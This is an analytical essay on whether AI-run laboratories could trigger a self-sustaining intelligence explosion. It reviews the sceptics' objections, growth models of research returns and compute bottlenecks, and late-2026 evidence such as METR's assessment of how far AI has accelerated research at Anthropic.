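Some objections work against a single program that studies and rewrites itself but are much weaker against a laboratory run by AI agents. Igor Aleksander, one of Chalmers's commentators, argued that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of the mind. Chalmers replies that machine learning can produce intelligence in quite different ways. Laboratories already improve models by trial and error without fully understanding them, and AI agents running a laboratory could do the same.

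François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture never acquire language. People with very high IQs don't gain proportionate power over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI over a long period, with the help of books, computers and institutions. He argued that such an AI, like a single person, could not design a better AI by itself.

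Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is much more regular than a random collection of problems. He illustrates this with a rule for guessing coin tosses devised in the eighteenth century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

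(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Four heads in a row therefore give a probability of 5/6 that the next toss will be heads. The rule doesn't help predict a fair coin, but it can learn any bias from experience, which makes it more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. Human intelligence is far more general than either, and people can even work on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for that environment.

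Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience, but denies that it necessarily needs a lot. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, which overtook all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. This shows that one system can outdo what a whole civilisation has learned about a problem. But Go has fixed rules that determine who has won, while testing a proposed improvement to an AI system may take a long and expensive experiment. AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence that research skill will improve as quickly.

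Chollet's point about culture is strongest against a lone program cut off from the tools that human researchers use. An AI-run laboratory would have papers, code, computers and thousands of agents, so it would already be the kind of larger system that he thinks intelligence needs. He could still argue that this system would improve no faster than the one we have, since he claims that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been roughly linear despite growing resources. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to affect a single unified agent.

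Salvaggio asked in November 2026 what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Something has to generate the signal that shows whether a system has improved, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. People outside the system still do much of this, so the program is only part of the loop that improves it. Burtsev draws the boundary around the whole laboratory, which resolves the question but doesn't guarantee that the agents can set good tests for themselves.

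### Objections that also apply to an AI-run laboratory

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone too near its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. He argues that self-amplifying improvement needs variety, but agents in a swarm are usually copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents did the engineering but kept going with approaches that had clearly failed. This is evidence only about the models of mid-2026, and Salvaggio accepts that a laboratory could seek variety by training different models for different jobs. The experiment still shows why adding more agents does not necessarily add more good ideas.

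Thorstad's five reasons for scepticism all apply to laboratories. He is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. His most general reason is that a claim of such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence, and showing that the growth is possible isn't enough. This is a fair demand to make of Chalmers and Bostrom, but someone who expects AI to speed up research tenfold for a few years is claiming much less and needs less evidence.

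Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder to catch, whether the anglers are humans or machines. He acknowledges that several models that predict explosive growth already include this effect, so the two sides disagree about its size.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky suggests that researchers who thought a thousand times faster but used ordinary computers might make progress fifty times as fast. By the same arithmetic, about 98% of the work would have to speed up with their thinking. Experiments on scarce chips probably take up more than the remaining 2%, although faster researchers could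 choose smaller and better experiments. Yudkowsky says that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, as the world economy has done for centuries. Even a tenfold limit would allow ten years of progress in one year.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors he describes are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes them overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. A laboratory run by AI would face the same limits because it would also need chips. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Neither shows how far AI could improve before the limits take effect. Better algorithms could also allow some improvement on existing chips.

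Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. How much this counts against an explosion depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty in his own argument, which can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Step 2 depends on how much sooner a stronger system reaches the next improvement, and neither a transistor count nor an Elo rating measures that.

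## When self-improvement would sustain itself

How soon a stronger AI reaches its next improvement depends on how much research it adds and on how much harder that improvement is to find. The economist Charles Jones combined these effects in a 1995 model of innovation, and Ord notes that several recent models of self-improving AI start from it.

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. In the model, *S* grows at a proportional rate of

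θ · *E*^λ · *S*^(−β).

*E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually lower. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, every doubling of *S* cuts the rate of progress by about 30% unless effort rises.

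With a constant number of human researchers, software progress slows. If their number doubles every year, progress settles at λ/β doublings a year. This ratio is the return to research, *r*.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Research effort *E* is then proportional to software *S*, and the growth rate becomes ​θ · *S*^(λ − β). Each doubling of software doubles the number of researchers but leaves them with harder problems. Progress accelerates only if the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, which requires λ to exceed β, or equivalently *r* to exceed 1. Good's argument in effect assumes this, because replacing every human researcher with a machine doesn't by itself raise *r*.

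### Three values of λ

Suppose the first doubling of software takes six months and β is 0.5. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | *r* | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | About 11 months | About 7 years | No finite total |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | About 3 months | About 3.7 years | About 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | About 8 days | Just under 20 months | About 20 months |

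With λ = 0.4, progress keeps slowing, but software still improves a thousandfold in about seven years. With λ = 0.6 or λ = 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so the formula gives infinite growth on a definite date. These paths can look very similar at first. After one year, software would be 3.8 times as good with λ = 0.4 and 4.2 times as good with λ = 0.6, a difference that rough measurements of AI progress could easily miss.

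No real process would follow the curve to infinity. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop it, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data on many subjects. *From AGI to ASI* notes that frictions typically turn such growth into an S-curve, but that nobody knows when they would start to matter for AI research. The ceiling could be very high. With λ = 1, a process that stopped after ten doublings would still have improved software a thousandfold in under twenty months.

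### Improvements come in generations

In the formula, every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In reality, somebody has to train, test and install a new model before it can help. Ord calls the length of one full cycle, from one improved model to the next, the "generation time".

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and, in each six-month generation, rises by the square of its current level. If the gains accumulated continuously, ability would become infinite after six months. If they came only at the end of each generation, ability would go from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and would pass 3 million after two and a half years. It would remain finite however long the process continued.

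Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough, because their sum has no limit. But if every generation must take at least, say, a day, ability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are.

Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum length for a generation, and therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through phases. Growth would accelerate while AI takes over the research and shortens each generation. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth would become a fast exponential, and eventually it would level off.

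People living through such a process would find it hard to tell where it was heading. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, it would never become infinite, though it might look like the approach to a singularity. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole course, so Ord regards accelerating returns over a limited period as only limited evidence of a singularity. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

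Some measures could become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite time horizon. Ord points out that it might still be less creative than a person, or need far more examples to learn something new.

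### How large is *r*?

If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied this relationship in other industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

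That ideas are getting harder to find means only that β is above zero. Acceleration depends on whether β is greater than λ, so people are wrong to treat this finding alone as evidence against an intelligence explosion, as they sometimes do. In chips, for example, the eighteenfold rise in research that Thorstad cites is a little over four doublings, while a transistor count that doubled every two years would have doubled more than 21 times over the same 43 years. That makes *r* about 5, even though ideas were becoming much harder to find. This doesn't mean *r* is 5 for AI software, partly because progress in chips also depended on enormous investment in factories.

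In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI systems might become dramatically more capable through better software alone, while sceptics often argue that an explosion would have to wait for better chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's historical estimates as evidence that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration when the amount of research labour is constant. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI therefore has to add research effort as well as better tools.

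To estimate *r* for AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year. Each year, staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. They combine this assumption with an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and get an *r* of 1, exactly the threshold. The same formula gives very different results with other estimates of algorithmic progress.

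| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 6 times | Performance across many benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The sixfold estimate comes from *From AGI to ASI*, and Cunningham and colleagues list the others. The table probably understates the uncertainty, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much computing power went into most models since 2024. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software progress didn't speed up in proportion, *r* is lower than these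 figures suggest.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of self-improvement. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this finding makes an explosion less likely but doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

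### The computing bottleneck

The calculation so far counts only researchers as research effort, but AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and about 90% for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

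Economists often describe this with a formula that combines labour (*L*) and computing (*C*) in equal shares:

*E* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5 and researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will cut its ratio of researchers to chips by about 5%. At this value of σ, the formula simplifies to *E* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*). If *L* and *C* both start at 1 and *C* stays there, doubling labour raises research effort from 1 to about 1.33, ten times the labour raises it to about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

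| σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |

The last three rows show why past data can't easily settle the matter. With ten times the labour, the results differ by less than 20%, but with unlimited labour, they range from sixteenfold to infinity.

A bottleneck can stop acceleration even when *r* is high. On the fastest path from before, with λ = 1, progress would never accelerate if σ were 0.5, labour and computing started out equal, and computing stayed fixed. The tenth doubling would then take more than six and a half years instead of eight days.

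The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software doubles in efficiency, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, so *C* rises with *L* and the bottleneck disappears. This works only if small experiments remain informative. If a new idea must be tested on a model close in size to the largest ones, each experiment needs more compute as models grow.

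In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from data on leading laboratories and got conflicting results. In their basic model, labour and computing replace each other easily. When they assume that experiments must keep up with the scale of the largest models, the two become complements, so more of one is of little use without the other. Both later worked with Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

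Training can run short of computing power too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Further gains in efficiency add nothing until the laboratory has more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need larger models.

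### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev describes the threshold with a number like the reproduction number of a disease, which tells us how many new infections each case causes:

reproduction number = closure × gain ÷ hardening.

Gain is how much a better AI could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the share of this gain that reaches the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. If closure is complete and hardening is constant, the reproduction number equals *r*. When the reproduction number is above 1, an extra improvement leads to larger improvements later, and when it is below 1, the effects die away.

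In Burtsev's model, more money or staff does not change the reproduction number, and the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the effect of an extra improvement can grow. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, that effect can at most double every six months, however large the budget.

The reproduction number can also rise above 1 and then fall back below it. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain stays at 3. Closure starts at 0.5 and hardening at 2, so the reproduction number is 0.75. A fifth of the way to the limit of the current approach to AI, closure has risen to 0.88 and hardening to 2.5, which gives 1.06. Halfway to the limit, closure is nearly 1, but hardening has reached 4, which brings the reproduction number back to about 0.75. A new kind of AI could raise the limit and start another period of self-amplification.

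Burtsev simulates several values of the gain. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across a broad range of tasks, halfway to the limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) 80% of the way.

| Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
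| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev has no measurements of the gain and chose 24 years for the case without feedback so that AGI would arrive around 2050, roughly as some surveys of experts suggest. In the simulations, even a gain of 0.5, far below the threshold, makes ASI arrive about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. Stronger feedback shortens the period after AGI much more than the period before it, so people who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive may still disagree widely about how soon ASI will follow.

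The threshold can also apply to a whole industry. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements amplify themselves even though they wouldn't in either laboratory alone. Hanson expected leaks between competitors to stop any one of them from getting far ahead. In Burtsev's model, the same leaks can push the industry over the threshold. In his simulation, an open industry gets from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a group of secretive laboratories, even though the open industry puts 20% less effort into research.

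### The 15% threshold

The simplest growth model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. This may be roughly true of a laboratory with no human researchers, but nobody runs one yet. Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption with quantities that a laboratory could measure while people and AI still work together. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1.

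Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying these elasticities gives the strength of the feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from different benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, doubling the computing power used for training seems to add about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If *r* is 1, the loop reaches the threshold when each extra point raises research effort by about 15%, which compounds to roughly a doubling over 4.5 points. This is the same condition as in the simple model, where doubling software efficiency has to double the amount of research.

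The best available estimate of the actual figure is crude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to only 9% a point. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to sustain itself.

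This conclusion is fragile. If *r* were 2.1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI tools improved a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. But making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort if experiments still depend on scarce chips.

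A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. If a training process has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that part a thousand times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts it is good at, and further progress then has to wait until the other parts improve.

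Their 15% figure also assumes that AI does not pay for its own expansion. In a fuller version of the model, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, and these make AI better still. The strengths of the loops add up, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would need to contribute about 0.44 more for self-improvement to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops partly because they would work more slowly. Outside investors currently fund much of the laboratories' spending, so investors' expectations may matter more than what AI earns.

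### Naam's larger gap

Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He wrote in September 2026 that, on the best current data, it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He credits the model to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. With the paper's other values unchanged, a gap of that size would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points, rather than four times. That view is not unreasonable, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, which would make the gap about 3.5 to 7 times.

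In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel will not close the gap. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents help solve many problems sooner, but they add less and less on harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. In the growth model, this would mean a low λ, which is a serious problem for any forecast that counts a million copies of a model as a million independent researchers. The problem is smaller if better software makes each agent more capable. Naam also accepts that the experimental data are limited.

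He also argues that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. This alone is weak evidence, because paths with an *r* of 0.8 and 1.2 are almost the same for the first year. Noahpinion reports a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems within a few years, and Patel expects the same combination of persistence and easily missed discoveries to work in AI research. If he is right, research effort could jump once AI reaches some level of ability, and past averages would not predict it. But a computer can check many proofs with little compute, while a new training method may need an experiment that uses a lot of it.

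A better test of Naam's figure is how much AI has already sped up progress. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength *k*, where *k* is below 1, eventually makes AI ability grow 1/(1 − *k*) times as fast as it would without the loop. Naam's figure puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should speed up progress by at most about 25%. A loop of strength 0.5 would double the rate of progress but not keep increasing it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. If AI caused most of that increase, the loop is considerably stronger than Naam thinks, but it could still be far too weak to sustain itself.

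## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Assistance means AI helps people do research, acceleration means models improve faster than before, and autonomy means AI does the research without people directing it. Assistance may not lead to acceleration, for instance if every experiment still has to wait for chips, and acceleration can happen while people direct all the research. Step 1 of the argument, in which AI takes over AI research, requires autonomy. Step 2 requires acceleration that keeps building on itself. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence of assistance, fairly good evidence of acceleration at one company, and little evidence of autonomy.

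### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they could examine, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. They also interviewed about fifteen key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

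Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

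METR's estimate depends on which models it includes. METR says its figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because it added data from models that Anthropic had not yet released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

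| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other laboratories' models as well | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations METR considered for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

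The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated how much faster its index had been rising up to Claude Mythos Preview. Growth had increased by a factor of about 1.9 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of more than four (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure rested on a gap of only two months between models. METR had several more months of data and three newer models, so its estimate is less sensitive to a single release, but outsiders can't test these newer models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

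Even a doubled rate of progress would not be an intelligence explosion unless the rate kept rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the rise will continue.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI over the same year.

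If METR is right about training compute, larger models alone can't explain the whole year's progress. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered why Anthropic's models had suddenly improved so much. Todd found a jump in model size more plausible than AI having made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A jump in size brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't keep repeating it at the same pace.

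METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably for the pace to double. Research work done by AI is an obvious candidate for such an input. METR's interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they were hard to interpret.

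If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, this corresponds to a feedback loop with a strength of about 0.4, assuming that AI contributed little before October 2025. The loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, and even the top of METR's confidence interval would give only about 0.5. But AI tools were improving quickly that year and feedback takes time to have its full effect, so the loop may now be stronger than these estimates.

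METR could also be wrong about the size of the acceleration. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. If a more typical rate for that period were 20% higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world abilities.

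In the same assessment, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. This is the most direct evidence so far against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments will soon cancel out the benefit of extra AI labour. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its current view.

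### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means that a claim of great public importance rests on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

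METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff, though it still depends on the company for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, used free access to Anthropic's models, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

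The estimate might be biased in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast, but its chief executive was calling for slower progress across the industry. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

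### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

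METR considers these numbers very weak evidence. They come from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and people put little effort into their answers. They also describe individual speedups, which don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. The company may gain even less if the finished work then waits for computing power or a colleague's decision.

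People also do different work when AI makes it easy. An engineer who asks Claude for ten charts she would never have drawn by hand may count all ten as extra output, even if only one was useful. And an employee who hasn't worked without AI for a year has to guess how long a task would have taken unaided.

Weak surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It added that the report had overlooked the possibility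 that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, the situation METR described in November.

### Experiments with researchers and programmers

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known one, an earlier METR trial in which AI tools caused a 20% slowdown among experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers believed that AI was making them faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports. The slowdown itself, however, applies to the tools of early 2025.

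METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefited most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably tell how long each task had taken.

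In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, which means giving an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

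This is good evidence that better models help researchers more, which is one of the links in step 2, but it is a small part of the argument. The pilot covers a single task whose result a computer can time, whereas much of research is deciding which task is worth doing. It also compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

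In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the company's shared software per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to it, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. To illustrate, suppose that research output depends on code and other work, that each can partly replace the other, and that code has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. The conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.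 If Claude writes three lines where a person would have written one, the true increase in code is less than threefold and output rises by about 40%. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### What the laboratories say about autonomy

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads" research, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index shows a rapid move towards autonomy, but outsiders can't tell whether the models judged each task's difficulty and importance correctly.

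The index is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI could also double the pace of research without leading any of the work, by helping people with all of it. Similarly, employees told METR in interviews that research was going faster mainly because AI was assisting people. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

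In the same month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's conclusion seven weeks later conflicts with this less than it seems to. METR's confidence interval includes values well below two, METR could draw on newer, unreleased models, and a sustained acceleration is a stricter test than a current rate. Anthropic had already raised its own estimates from at least 1.5 to 1.7 in its reports on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

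The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic did not immediately accept or reject this. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

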